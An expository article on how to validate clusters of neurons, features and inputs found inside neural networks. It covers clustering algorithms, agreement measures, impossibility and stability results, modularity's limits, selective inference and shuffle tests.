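# Validating Clusters Found Inside Neural Networks

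## What is clustered inside a neural network, and what would make a cluster real

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, or neurons. Each unit adds up weighted signals from other units and passes on a number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network does some task well, such as recognising handwritten digits or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody decides what each unit is for, and a modern network has too many units to study one at a time.

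Clustering is a common way to get a shorter description. A clustering, or partition, assigns each item to a group, called a cluster, whose members resemble one another more than they resemble other items. Biologists use clustering to delimit species, and marketing departments use it to divide up customers. Researchers who study neural networks use it to reach conclusions like "these forty neurons deal with punctuation". Such a conclusion combines a grouping, which an algorithm produced, with a meaning, which a person usually assigned afterwards. Either can be wrong. Many clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the data contain any, as Hennig (2015) points out in *Clustering strategy and method selection*. A wrong grouping is less obvious than a wrong meaning, because people naturally assume that an algorithm that returned six clusters found six in the data.

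### A tree of words from 1990

An early, well-known case shows both the benefits and the risks. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small network to predict the next word in a stream of short artificial sentences such as "woman smash plate". A program generated 10,000 of these sentences from 29 words by filling in templates (for example, a human noun, then an eating verb, then a food noun). Each word entered the network as a string of 31 digits with a single 1, so nothing in the input indicated that "cat" and "mouse" had anything in common. The network had 150 hidden units (units between input and output) and another 150 that fed the previous hidden activations back in, so its response to a word depended on the words before it.

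After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the 150 hidden activations at each of roughly 27,000 word positions. He averaged the activations for each of the 29 words and clustered the averages into a tree. Verbs fell on one main branch and nouns on the other. The verbs divided further by whether they take a direct object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, then into humans, large animals, small animals, breakable things and food. Nobody had given the network these categories. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) had already clustered hidden activations in a network of the same design in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*.

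In a footnote, Elman reports a warning from a colleague, Tony Plate, that averaging hidden activations over every occurrence of a word could give similar results for words of the same class, even in a network that had learned nothing. The activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same kinds of word, so "chase" and "see" are averaged over much the same contexts. Elman responded by clustering all of the individual activation patterns without averaging. No occurrence of a word landed on another word's branch, and the upper part of the tree did not change.

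That check shows that the words form groups of their own without any averaging. It is weaker evidence about learning, because once all the occurrences of "chase" sit on one branch, most versions of the method join that branch to others using distances that again pool over contexts. The direct test would be to run an untrained copy of the network through the same steps.

Another of Elman's experiments has a similar ambiguity. He replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", and ran the new text through the frozen network. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held, which Elman reads as a sign that the network predicts something like "man" in those positions. But the digit for "zog" had never been on during training, so training had not shaped its connections. The context therefore put "zog" among the human nouns, by the route Plate had described.

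### Neurons, heads, features and inputs

Elman clustered inputs, but parts of a network can be clustered in the same way. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) groups the neurons of a hidden layer, for instance in a network that classifies handwritten digits, and treats each group of similar neurons as a candidate module. Researchers also cluster the attention heads in transformers, the design behind current language models. For each word, a head computes how much information to bring in from each earlier word. One cluster might hold all the heads that draw mostly on the word immediately before.

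Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward items to group. Many researchers therefore work with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that direction for the current input. There are usually many more directions than numbers in x, but training penalises or caps the number of strengths above zero, so only a few are active at once. An SAE feature is a direction together with its strength. One feature might be active on the names of months and another on the days of the week, and a clustering of features could put both into a calendar group. An SAE is not itself a clustering in the sense used here, because one input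 can activate several features, while a partition puts each item in exactly one cluster.

Researchers still often cluster inputs because a person can look at them directly. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, describe an example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. In a network trained to label chest X-rays, the activations for images labelled pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) formed a large cluster of patients with chest drains. Doctors insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, so a model that only detects drains is no use for diagnosis. Researchers can also group inputs by their gradients. An input's gradient lists how the error on that input would change with each weight, so similar changes to the network would reduce the error on inputs with similar gradients.

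### From items to a labelled cluster

Every such study involves a series of choices. Hennig adopts a list of seven from the statistician Glenn Milligan. The most important for neural networks are the items, the similarity measure, the algorithm, the number of clusters and the label.

The similarity measure scores how alike two items are, and the choice of measure determines much of the result before any clustering begins. Lange and colleagues compare several measures for neurons. Absolute covariance is high for two neurons that rise and fall together across the dataset, and equally high for two that always move in opposite directions. Another measure uses second derivatives of the network's error, and counts two neurons as similar if the effect of changing one depends strongly on the value of the other. Two neurons could be similar by the first measure because they respond to the same images,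 but not by the second because their effects on the output are unrelated.

The scale of the variables also affects which clusters are found. Hennig notes that if one variable has values around 1,000 and another lies between 0 and 1, the larger one will dominate a method based on ordinary distance, whatever pattern the smaller one contains. A neuron with unusually large activations will dominate in the same way. Nguyen and Kornblith rescale each image's activations to unit length before clustering and report that this improves the match with known categories.

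Either the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, or another setting determines it. Nguyen and Kornblith knew how many subclasses each of their image classes contained and asked for between one and ten times as many clusters, to leave room for finer structure. Analysts usually have no such number to start from. There are many formulas for choosing k, but Hennig argues that each one defines the best count rather than estimating a true one, so the user still has to choose a definition.

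After the algorithm forms a cluster, a person, or now often a language model, reads some of its members and writes a label describing what they seem to share. The algorithm does not use this label.

### How the algorithms work

**k-means** starts with k centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It aims to minimise the sum of squared distances from items to their centres, but different starting centres can lead to different partitions. It tends to produce round clusters of similar size, largely regardless of whether there are gaps between them.

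**Hierarchical clustering** usually starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at some height gives a partition. Versions differ in how they measure closeness between clusters. Single linkage uses the nearest pair of members, which can produce long, chain-like clusters. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair. Ward's method chooses the merge that adds least to the squared distances within clusters.

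**Spectral clustering** works on a graph, in which items are nodes and similarities are weighted connections. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) sets out the steps. The connection weights form a matrix W, a diagonal matrix D holds each node's total weight, and the graph Laplacian is L = D − W. The method takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, describes each item by its k entries in them, and runs k-means on those descriptions. If the graph consists of k separate pieces, all the items in a piece get identical descriptions, so k-means can easily group them. Real graphs are messier, but items in a nearly separate piece should still get nearly identical descriptions. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) applies a normalised version to neurons joined by their weights and scores the result by the normalised cut, the share of connection weight that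 leaves each cluster.

**Community detection** also divides a graph, most often by searching for a partition with high modularity, Q, which is the share of connection weight that falls inside clusters minus the share that a null model would put there. A null model is a comparison system that lacks the structure being tested for but otherwise matches the real system. The usual one here keeps each node's total weight and otherwise connects nodes at random. For example, if six neurons form two triangles joined by one extra connection, six of the seven connections lie inside a triangle. Each triangle holds half of all the connection ends, so the null model would put on average a quarter of the weight inside each, or half in total, and Q = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36. Putting all six neurons in one cluster gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. The Louvain and Leiden algorithms search for high Q by moving nodes between clusters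 as long as Q rises, then repeating the process with whole clusters treated as nodes. Modularity has known limitations that theory can describe precisely.

**HDBSCAN** looks for dense regions and, unlike the other methods in their usual form, can leave items out. An item's core distance is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, for a chosen m. HDBSCAN replaces the distance between items a and b with the largest of a's core distance, b's core distance and their ordinary distance. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains that this keeps sparse points at least their core distance away from everything else. Single linkage then builds a tree from the new distances. When a branch splits off with fewer items than a minimum size, *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) counts the split as spurious and lets those items drop out of the parent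 cluster. Items that end up in no cluster count as noise.

The methods can disagree on the same data even when all of them work correctly. When a ball of points sits inside a wide ring, the ring is one cluster if a cluster means a connected region with a gap around it, but not if it means a set of items close to a common centre. Textbooks often use this picture as proof that k-means fails, because k-means cuts the ring into pieces. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, objects that the largest distances in the picture are between points of the ring itself.

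### Measuring agreement between two partitions

Many checks on a clustering compare two partitions of the same items, for example from two runs, or from one run and a set of known categories. Cluster names can't be matched directly, because cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 4 in the next. The Rand index avoids this problem by using pairs of items. It is the share of pairs that are together in both partitions or apart in both.

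Suppose one partition of six items is {1,2,3}{4,5,6} and another is {1,2}{3,4,5,6}. Of the 15 pairs of items, both partitions join 4 (1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6) and both separate 6 pairs, so they agree on 10 and the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. With many clusters, however, any partition separates most pairs, and Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, finds that the index is close to 1 for almost any reasonable clustering.

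The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts what chance would give. The first partition joins 6 pairs and the second joins 7, so random partitions with the same cluster sizes would jointly join 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs on average. The formula takes the average of 6 and 7 as the maximum:

ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

Identical partitions have an ARI of 1 and random ones average 0, but in small samples the scores of random partitions can vary widely. There are 15 ways to choose which two items form the small cluster. Six of them give the same 0.32 as above and the other nine give −0.22, so a random partition would score 0.32 two times in five. An ARI from a handful of attention heads therefore needs to be reported with the range of values expected by chance. With thousands of items, the chance values are usually close to 0.

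Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same idea to mutual information, which measures how much knowing an item's cluster in one partition tells us about its cluster in the other. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) covers this family of measures and how to correct them for chance. In the six-item example, the two partitions share 0.46 bits, while random partitions with the same cluster sizes share 0.18 bits on average. We use the average information in the two partitions, 0.96 bits, as the maximum, so AMI = (0.46 − 0.18) / (0.96 − 0.18) ≈ 0.36.

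Both ARI and AMI have biases. Fränti warns that when cluster sizes are very uneven, ARI mostly reflects agreement on the largest clusters. Normalised mutual information, which is related to AMI, tends to be high when there are many clusters. In one of Fränti's examples, an algorithm misplaced 18 of 100 clusters and still scored 0.96.

### Four things "real" can mean

There is no agreed definition of a true cluster. Hennig distinguishes realist aims, where the researcher wants to discover structure that already exists, from constructive aims, where the researcher only wants a convenient division. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) likewise argue in *Clustering* that a clustering should always be studied in the context of its end use. Someone who sorts a million images to browse them, for example, doesn't need gaps between the groups. Claims about how a network works are mostly realist,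 and researchers who call a cluster real may be claiming any of four things.

Calling a cluster real may mean that gaps separate the items. The evidence for this comes from comparing a measure of separation with the same measure on data without groups. A bell-shaped cloud is a common null model, but Hennig cautions that data can depart from it because of outliers or a skewed shape and still contain no meaningful clusters. A significant result for the whole dataset also does not validate each cluster in it. A tree like Elman's is not evidence of gaps on its own, because hierarchical clustering builds a tree from any data. Elman called the hierarchy "soft", with some categories far apart and others with less distinct boundaries.

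The claim may instead be that the grouping recurs. Researchers test this by repeating the analysis on a new sample of data, with a new seed (the number that fixes an algorithm's random choices) or on a newly trained network, and comparing the partitions by ARI or AMI. A grouping can recur even when no gaps separate the clusters. Hennig observes that if points evenly fill a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, k-means with two clusters will cut it in half at nearly the same place every time. Clusters can also match known categories without recurring. Nguyen and Kornblith found that clusters from separate training runs matched the true image subclasses about equally well but differed greatly from run to run.

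A stronger claim is that the network uses the group to produce its output. Activations alone cannot establish this, because a network may carry information that its output never uses. Testing the claim requires switching the group off or on and checking whether the output changes in the predicted way, and by more than it does for other groups of the same size. For example, the chest-drain cluster shows that the X-ray network's activations distinguish images with drains. Finding out whether the network's diagnoses depend on the drains would require removing the drains from the images, or the corresponding signal from the network. A group can pass this test without any gap around it, for instance if it is one stretch of a continuum.

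Finally, the claim may be that the label fits. One can test this by checking whether someone who has only the label can predict which new items belong to the cluster, or whether the cluster matches categories that the experimenter built in. Elman's case is unusually favourable because a program with explicit word classes wrote all the sentences. Even so, the text does not fully support one of the labels. The branch that Elman calls "large animals" matches the program's class of aggressive nouns, such as "dragon" and "monster", which it placed before verbs like "smash" and "eat", but nothing in the text had to do with size.

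## What can be proved about finding clusters

Statisticians and network scientists have proved several limits on clustering that hold for any kind of item, including neurons and SAE features. Some restrict what a clustering method can return, and others restrict what we can conclude from a high score, a repeatable partition or a small p-value.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, showed that three modest-sounding requirements on a clustering method contradict one another. A method here is any rule that takes the distances between all pairs of items and returns one partition. The requirements, or axioms, are:

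- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances leads the method to return it.
- Consistency: if distances inside the returned clusters shrink and distances between them grow, the method still returns the same clusters.

A short argument shows why scale invariance, consistency and richness conflict. Suppose a method puts everything in one cluster with distances A, and returns some other partition with distances B. If we shrink all the distances in B by a common factor until each is smaller than its counterpart in A, scale invariance requires the method to still return B's partition. But we could also get these shrunken distances by shrinking the distances inside A's single cluster, so consistency requires the method to return one cluster, which is a contradiction. A scale-invariant,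 consistent method that ever returns a single cluster must therefore always do so, as *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) also proves for points in ordinary space. This means that no scale-invariant, consistent method can satisfy richness.

This matters for validation because a single cluster means that the method found no groups in the data. A method that satisfies the other two axioms cannot return one cluster for some data and more than one for others.

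Any two of the axioms can be satisfied together, and single linkage satisfies a different pair depending on when it stops merging. It violates richness if it stops at k clusters, scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

Critics reject consistency more often than the other axioms. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, point out that shrinking the distances inside a cluster can split it into two tight groups, which a consistent method must still keep as one cluster. Two earlier replies change the problem. In 2008 Ben-David and Ackerman proposed applying the axioms to a quality measure, which scores partitions, instead of to a clustering method. Consistency then requires only that a partition's score does not fall when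 its clusters become tighter or farther apart. Another partition's score may rise more, so the contradiction disappears. In 2009 Zadeh and Ben-David fixed the number of clusters, k, in advance and required richness only among partitions into k clusters. Single linkage stopped at k clusters satisfies that version of the axioms.

Both replies are sound, but neither can be used to determine whether the data contain groups. A method with a fixed k will divide even structureless data into k clusters. A quality measure scores every partition but doesn't establish how high structureless data would score.

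Kuroda and colleagues avoid the contradiction differently, by letting the method return a tree of nested clusters. They prove that infinitely many methods satisfy the tree versions of the axioms, and that any finite collection of these methods agrees on clusters that are sufficiently well separated. A version of single linkage that can merge several clusters at once satisfies these axioms, but the corresponding versions of complete linkage and Ward's method do not, so the guarantee of agreement doesn't cover them. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) proves an impossibility theorem like Kleinberg's for every connected graph with at least three nodes.

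### What stability measures when data are plentiful

Many analysts repeat a clustering on new samples and choose the k that gives the most repeatable partition. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that the reasoning behind this method can fail badly with large samples. The reasoning is that the algorithm has to split a true cluster if k is too large and merge clusters if k is too small, and that in either case its choice of clusters will vary from sample to sample.

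One analysis of clustering stability applies to algorithms that minimise an objective, such as the sum of squared distances in k-means, assuming they find the minimum. Two independent samples give two partitions, whose disagreement is one minus their Rand index. The algorithm is stable if the expected disagreement shrinks to zero as the samples grow. This happens when a single partition is best for the underlying distribution, because the partitions from both samples approach it. When the data have a symmetry that turns each best partition into a different one, the samples can lead to different partitions, and the expected disagreement does not shrink to zero. Neither condition depends on whether k is the correct number of clusters.

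An evenly filled line segment behaves like Hennig's evenly filled rectangle. It contains no groups, but k-means is stable on it for every k. If the segment is bent into a circle, the best partition consists of k equal arcs, but every rotation of those arcs is equally good, so where the cuts fall depends on random variation in the sample. The expected ARI between the partitions of two large samples is (2k − 3)/(3k − 3), which is 0.33 for two arcs, 0.5 for three and 0.63 for ten. An analyst who saw an ARI of 0.63 might easily conclude that there were ten groups with slightly blurred edges. Language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, roughly as a circle, so this case is plausible in practice.

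Ben-David and colleagues also give an example that does contain groups. Half the points evenly fill the interval from 0 to 4, and the other half fill the interval from 12 to 16. With k = 3, k-means has to split one of the intervals. Splitting either one is equally good, so the result is unstable, as the usual reasoning predicts. But if one interval holds slightly more than half of the points, splitting that one is always better. With enough data, k = 3 then becomes stable, although there are still only two groups.

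Von Luxburg's later overview, *Clustering Stability* (2010), qualifies this conclusion. In practice, k-means often stops at a local optimum that depends on its starting centres. For example, if the data form two well-separated, bell-shaped groups on a line, and k-means runs with k = 3 and at least one starting centre in each group, it splits the first group about half the time and the second group the other half. The results therefore do vary when k is too large. With k = 2, it returns the same two groups each time. If k is too small, however, the result may be stable or unstable, depending on details such as the relative sizes of the groups. Von Luxburg also limits the argument to around ten clusters, rather than a hundred, so it is a poor guide to the number of groups among thousands of SAE features.

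Stability has some connection with gaps. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that instability can't be much larger than the share of the data lying near the cluster boundaries, so boundaries that run through empty space give stable results. But a stable result doesn't guarantee that the boundaries run through empty space, because Ben-David and von Luxburg also constructed stable clusterings whose boundaries run through dense regions. Von Luxburg considers those examples artificial and expects them to be rare in practice, although the evenly filled segment is a simple example.

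### High modularity without modules

A high modularity score (Q) does not prove that a network has real modules, although modularity looks safer than stability because it subtracts what a null model would give. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy) mentions a rule of thumb that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules, but *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral) showed that purely random graphs can pass this test.

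In one example, each pair among 200 nodes has a 2% chance of a link, which gives about 400 links. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal modules would put about 8 links inside each module. An algorithm that maximises Q picks the best of a huge number of possible divisions, and the best typically has about 36 links inside each module. The seven modules then contain 252 of the 400 links, or 63%. Under the null model, only a seventh of the links would fall inside modules, so Q ≈ 0.63 − 0.14 = 0.49. Subtracting 0.14 would be right for a division chosen before anyone looked at the links, but it doesn't correct for the algorithm's search through so many divisions.

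Guimerà and colleagues conclude that analysts should compare a network's best Q with the best Q of random graphs. This corrects for the search, but a network without modules can still pass the comparison. Their formulas for regular rings give an example. If 1,000 nodes lie on a ring and each has links to the five nearest nodes on either side, the best Q is about 0.89, against about 0.32 for a random graph with the same number of links. The ring is far from random, but every node on it is in the same position as every other, so its "modules" are arbitrary arcs, like the ones k-means cuts from a circle.

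### Modules that disappear, and partitions that nearly tie

Maximising Q can also hide modules that are obvious to the eye. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of cliques, with a single link connecting each clique to the next. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another. With 30 cliques of five nodes, treating each clique as a module gives Q = 0.876. Joining neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.888, so the highest-scoring partition is not the one with 30 modules.

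This follows from the null model, under which merging two modules raises Q whenever there are more links between them than d₁d₂/2L, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of link ends in the two modules and L is the number of links in the network. Each clique here has 22 link ends and the network has 330 links, so the threshold is 22 × 22 / 660 ≈ 0.73, and a single link exceeds it. Adding more cliques lowers the threshold further, even though the original cliques haven't changed. When only single links connect the modules, Fortunato and Barthélemy find that Q can't separate two neighbours with fewer than about √(L/2) internal links each. In a network with a million links, this is about 700 internal links, so Q can fail to separate even cliques of 37 nodes. Modules with more outside connections can go undetected at much larger sizes.

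Not every network has this problem. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) took the same cliques and spread each one's outside connection weight evenly over all the others. Merging two cliques then never raised Q, however many cliques there were. The paper, *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, attributes the limit to a mismatch between the real connections and a null model in which any node may connect to any other. Neurons in a plain layered network connect only to neighbouring layers, so the usual null model is wrong for such a network.

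The Constant Potts Model, an alternative to modularity, has no resolution limit under one published definition of the term. But meeting that definition does not guarantee that a method will separate the cliques in the ring. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) notes that a method that simply returns each connected piece of a graph also meets it, and that method would put the whole ring into one module.

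Even when the intended partition has the highest Q, many other partitions have a Q almost as high. Good and colleagues calculate that in a network of k similar modules with few links between them, merging two modules lowers Q by at most 2/k², or 0.005 for 20 modules. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways to merge connected modules, or 524,288 for k = 20, and many of the resulting partitions have nearly the same Q as the best one.

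These alternatives can differ even in their largest modules. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of the metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, which has 482 nodes. When they kept the nine largest modules in each partition and merged the rest, the average disagreement between partitions fell by only 0.05%, so nearly all of it concerned the large modules. If a researcher labels the largest module from one run of Louvain or Leiden, another run with almost the same Q may contain no such module.

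### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced the gap statistic in 2001 as a way of choosing k. Unlike many such formulas, it can return the answer k = 1. Let W(k) be the sum of squared distances from the items to their cluster centres. W(k) falls as k grows, whatever the data look like, so the question is whether it falls faster than it would without groups. The analyst generates reference data sets whose points evenly fill the range of the real data, clusters them in the same way, and computes

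Gap(k) = average of log W(k) over the reference sets − log W(k) for the real data

The rule is to take the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least as large as Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for random variation among the reference sets.

Splitting data from one normal distribution (a bell curve) in half reduces W to 36% of its original value. Splitting the reference data, which fill an interval evenly, reduces it to 25%. Because W falls less for the real data than for the reference data, the gap shrinks and the rule correctly gives one cluster. For two equal normal groups with means six standard deviations apart, the split reduces W to about 10%, and the rule gives two clusters.

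The method fails for points on a circle when the reference points fill a square around it. Two clusters reduce W to 59% for the circle and 63% for the square, and four clusters reduce it to 19% and 25%. The relative difference keeps growing because W falls roughly as 1/k² for arcs of a circle but only as 1/k for pieces of a square. With enough data, the rule therefore keeps adding clusters. These clusters reflect the difference in shape between a circle and a filled square, not groups in the data.

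### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

The gap statistic assesses a whole partition. Comparing the means of two particular clusters with a simple t-test is not a reliable way to find out whether they differ, as a small example shows.

If we draw 200 numbers from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and split them at their mean, the upper half averages about +0.80 and the lower half about −0.80. The standard deviation within each half is about 0.60, so the standard error of the difference is 0.60 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.085, and a t-test comparing the halves gives t = 1.60/0.085 ≈ 19. Values above about 2 normally count as significant, yet the data contain no separate groups. More data makes the error worse, since t would be about 59 with 2,000 numbers.

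The threshold of 2 is correct for groups that the analyst chose before seeing the data. If we repeat the whole procedure, including the split, on new samples from a single normal distribution, t falls between about 17 and 21 in 95% of cases. Two real groups of 100 with means three standard deviations apart would give a t of about 24. That is unusual for this procedure, while 19 is not, although both are far above 2.

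This double use of data, sometimes called "double dipping", arises in genetics when researchers cluster cells by gene activity and then test the same cells for genes that differ between the clusters (*Post-clustering difference testing*, 2022). *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) applies the term to any attempt to validate clusters on the data used to find them. In simulations in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), the naive test rejected a true hypothesis of no difference in 85% to 100% of runs.

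Holding back half the data does not prevent false positives. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) clustered one part of a data set with no real clusters, assigned each point in the other part to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested only those new points. The test still produced far too many false positives, because the assignment used the same values as the test. In the example above, learning the cut from 100 numbers and applying it to 100 new ones would still give a t-statistic of about 13.

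Their remedy, selective inference, compares the observed difference only with differences from data sets that would have produced the same two clusters. Gao and colleagues calculate how often, among those data sets, the difference would be at least as large as the one observed if the clusters had the same true mean. To do this, they move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means and leave everything else in place. They work out at which distances the algorithm would still return the same clusters, and compare the observed distance only with those.

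In the split-normal example, the two means are 1.596 apart. Moving the halves closer together by 0.0125 is enough, on average, to push a point near the middle across the cut and change the clusters. The test therefore compares the observed 1.596 only with distances above about 1.583. If there is no true difference, about 37% of those distances would be 1.596 or more, so p ≈ 0.37 and the difference is no longer significant. With two widely separated groups, the middle would be nearly empty, so the halves could move much further before any point crossed, and p would be tiny.

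Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022). They consider only data sets that would produce the same assignments at every step of the algorithm. Conditioning on every step makes the calculation manageable but can make real differences harder to detect.

The original method also requires the analyst to know how noisy the data are. If the analyst in the split-normal example assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the test would give a false positive in about 47% of samples instead of 5%. Assuming too much noise is safer but makes real differences harder to detect. Yun and Barber (2023), in *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance*, developed a version for an unknown noise level. Chen and Gao allow the noise to differ and correlate across variables in unknown ways, but they test a stricter hypothesis, that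 all the items in both clusters share one true mean.

A more important limitation for claims about neural networks is that these tests detect differences in means and do not detect gaps. Suppose the 200 numbers are scores for 200 neurons, a quarter of their variance is noise, and the rest reflects true differences that follow a smooth bell curve. The upper and lower halves then have different true means, and the test would detect this in about 47% of samples, even though the neurons form a continuum. A significant result is therefore evidence that chance doesn't fully explain the difference, but not evidence that there are two kinds of neuron.

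### Validity relative to a purpose

Several of these results leave a choice that cannot be made from the data alone, such as which axiom to give up or which of half a million near-equal partitions to report. Good and colleagues say that choosing the scientifically meaningful partition takes outside information, and that this defeats the purpose of finding modules from connections alone. Hennig accepts the need for outside information, as do von Luxburg and colleagues, because they hold that a clustering is valid only relative to a purpose.

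Hennig and von Luxburg and colleagues are right that the same partition of the same data can be valid for one use and not for another, and the circle is an example. Suppose a researcher wants to replace each point's position with one of four codes and lose as little accuracy as possible. Four equal arcs reduce the squared error to 19% of its original value, and they work equally well wherever the first arc starts, so the partition is good for this purpose. Now suppose the researcher claims that a network handles the points with four separate mechanisms, one for each arc. Rotating the arcs would give equally strong support for four different mechanisms, so the partition is no evidence for the claim.

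Even when validity depends on the researcher's purpose, a clustering can be invalid, because the data can show that it fails to serve the stated purpose. An engineer dividing the ring of 30 cliques among 15 computers may reasonably prefer pairs of cliques, because this cuts fewer links. But it is false to describe each pair as one evenly connected group, whatever the description is for.

The argument is weakest when the purpose is vague or chosen after the clustering. An analyst who thinks of a use for the clusters after seeing them is choosing a hypothesis and testing it on the same data, much like the t-test on the split normal distribution. "Understanding the network" is too vague a purpose to rule out any partition. Predicting which outputs will change when a cluster of neurons is switched off is specific enough, because the prediction can be wrong.

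## Comparison with shuffled networks

A shuffle test compares a network's clustering score with the scores of randomly rearranged copies. The analyst turns the network into a graph, clusters the graph and scores the partition. The analyst then rearranges part of the network at random and repeats all three steps, usually for dozens or thousands of copies. Every copy goes through the same search for a good partition, so the comparison accounts for any improvement in the score that comes from the search itself.

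### The normalised cut

Filan, Casper, Hod and colleagues ran shuffle tests on a wide range of image-recognition networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. In their graphs of plain layered networks, every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and the absolute value of a weight is the strength of that connection. They apply spectral clustering and score the partition by its normalised cut:

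n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

Here W(X) is the total weight of the connections that leave cluster X. The volume, vol(X), is the sum of the connection weights of all the neurons in X, so it counts each internal connection twice. For two triangles joined by one connection, each triangle has one connection leaving it and a volume of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29.

The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by k, the number of clusters. If we pick a cluster at random, then pick one of its connection ends with probability proportional to the connection's weight, n-cut/k is the chance that the connection leads out of the cluster. Filan and colleagues use 12 clusters, so an n-cut of 9 means a 75% chance.

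A lower n-cut means higher absolute clusterability. Relative clusterability compares the trained network's n-cut with those of 50 shuffled copies, made by randomly rearranging the weights within each layer. If r of the copies have an n-cut at least as low as the trained network's, the one-sided p-value is (r + 1)/(50 + 1). The added ones count the trained network itself as one of the possible arrangements. The smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.0196, which occurs when every copy has a higher n-cut than the trained network. The p-value is the same whether the copies' n-cuts are slightly higher or much higher, so the size of the difference matters too.

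### From "surprisingly modular" to "often clusterable"

This work was first titled *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). A reader's summary from March 2020, which uses that title, notes that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were an exception and tended to be less modular than their shuffled copies. The title later became *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* replaced that paper in 2021. Its abstract describes trained networks as "often clusterable" relative to shuffled ones, and its conclusion expresses only "hope that networks are also in some sense modular".

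The plain networks in the 2021 paper had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each condition and measured them before and after pruning, which set 90% of the weights to zero. They trained some of the networks with dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each step, or with L1 or L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights.

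They also tested convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. In these networks, the nodes are channels, each holding the output of one filter. VGG is a larger convolutional design. The table shows selected results, averaged over five networks.

| Network and data | Training | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, digits | standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
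| Plain, digits | pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, digits | dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, digits | L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Plain, digits | L2, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | L2 | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

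All 40 plain networks trained without L1 or L2 had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles. The difference is consistent but small. In a pruned digit network, a connection leads out of its cluster 74% of the time, against 77% in the shuffled copies. Dropout widens the gap to 70% against 77%, possibly because it leads neurons to duplicate one another. Pruning lowers the n-cut by 1.14, but it also lowers the n-cut of the shuffled copies by 0.98, so most of the drop comes from having fewer connections. The pruned networks also passed this comparison with four, seven or ten clusters, but not with two.

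The L1 networks did far worse than their shuffles. A likely reason is that L1 leaves a few strong weights among many negligible ones. Shuffling scatters the strong weights, so many of them join pairs of neurons that have no other strong connection, and such pairs make excellent clusters. In a working network, the strong weights have to form paths from the pixels to the outputs, which keeps the graph connected. A shuffled network can therefore contain clusters.

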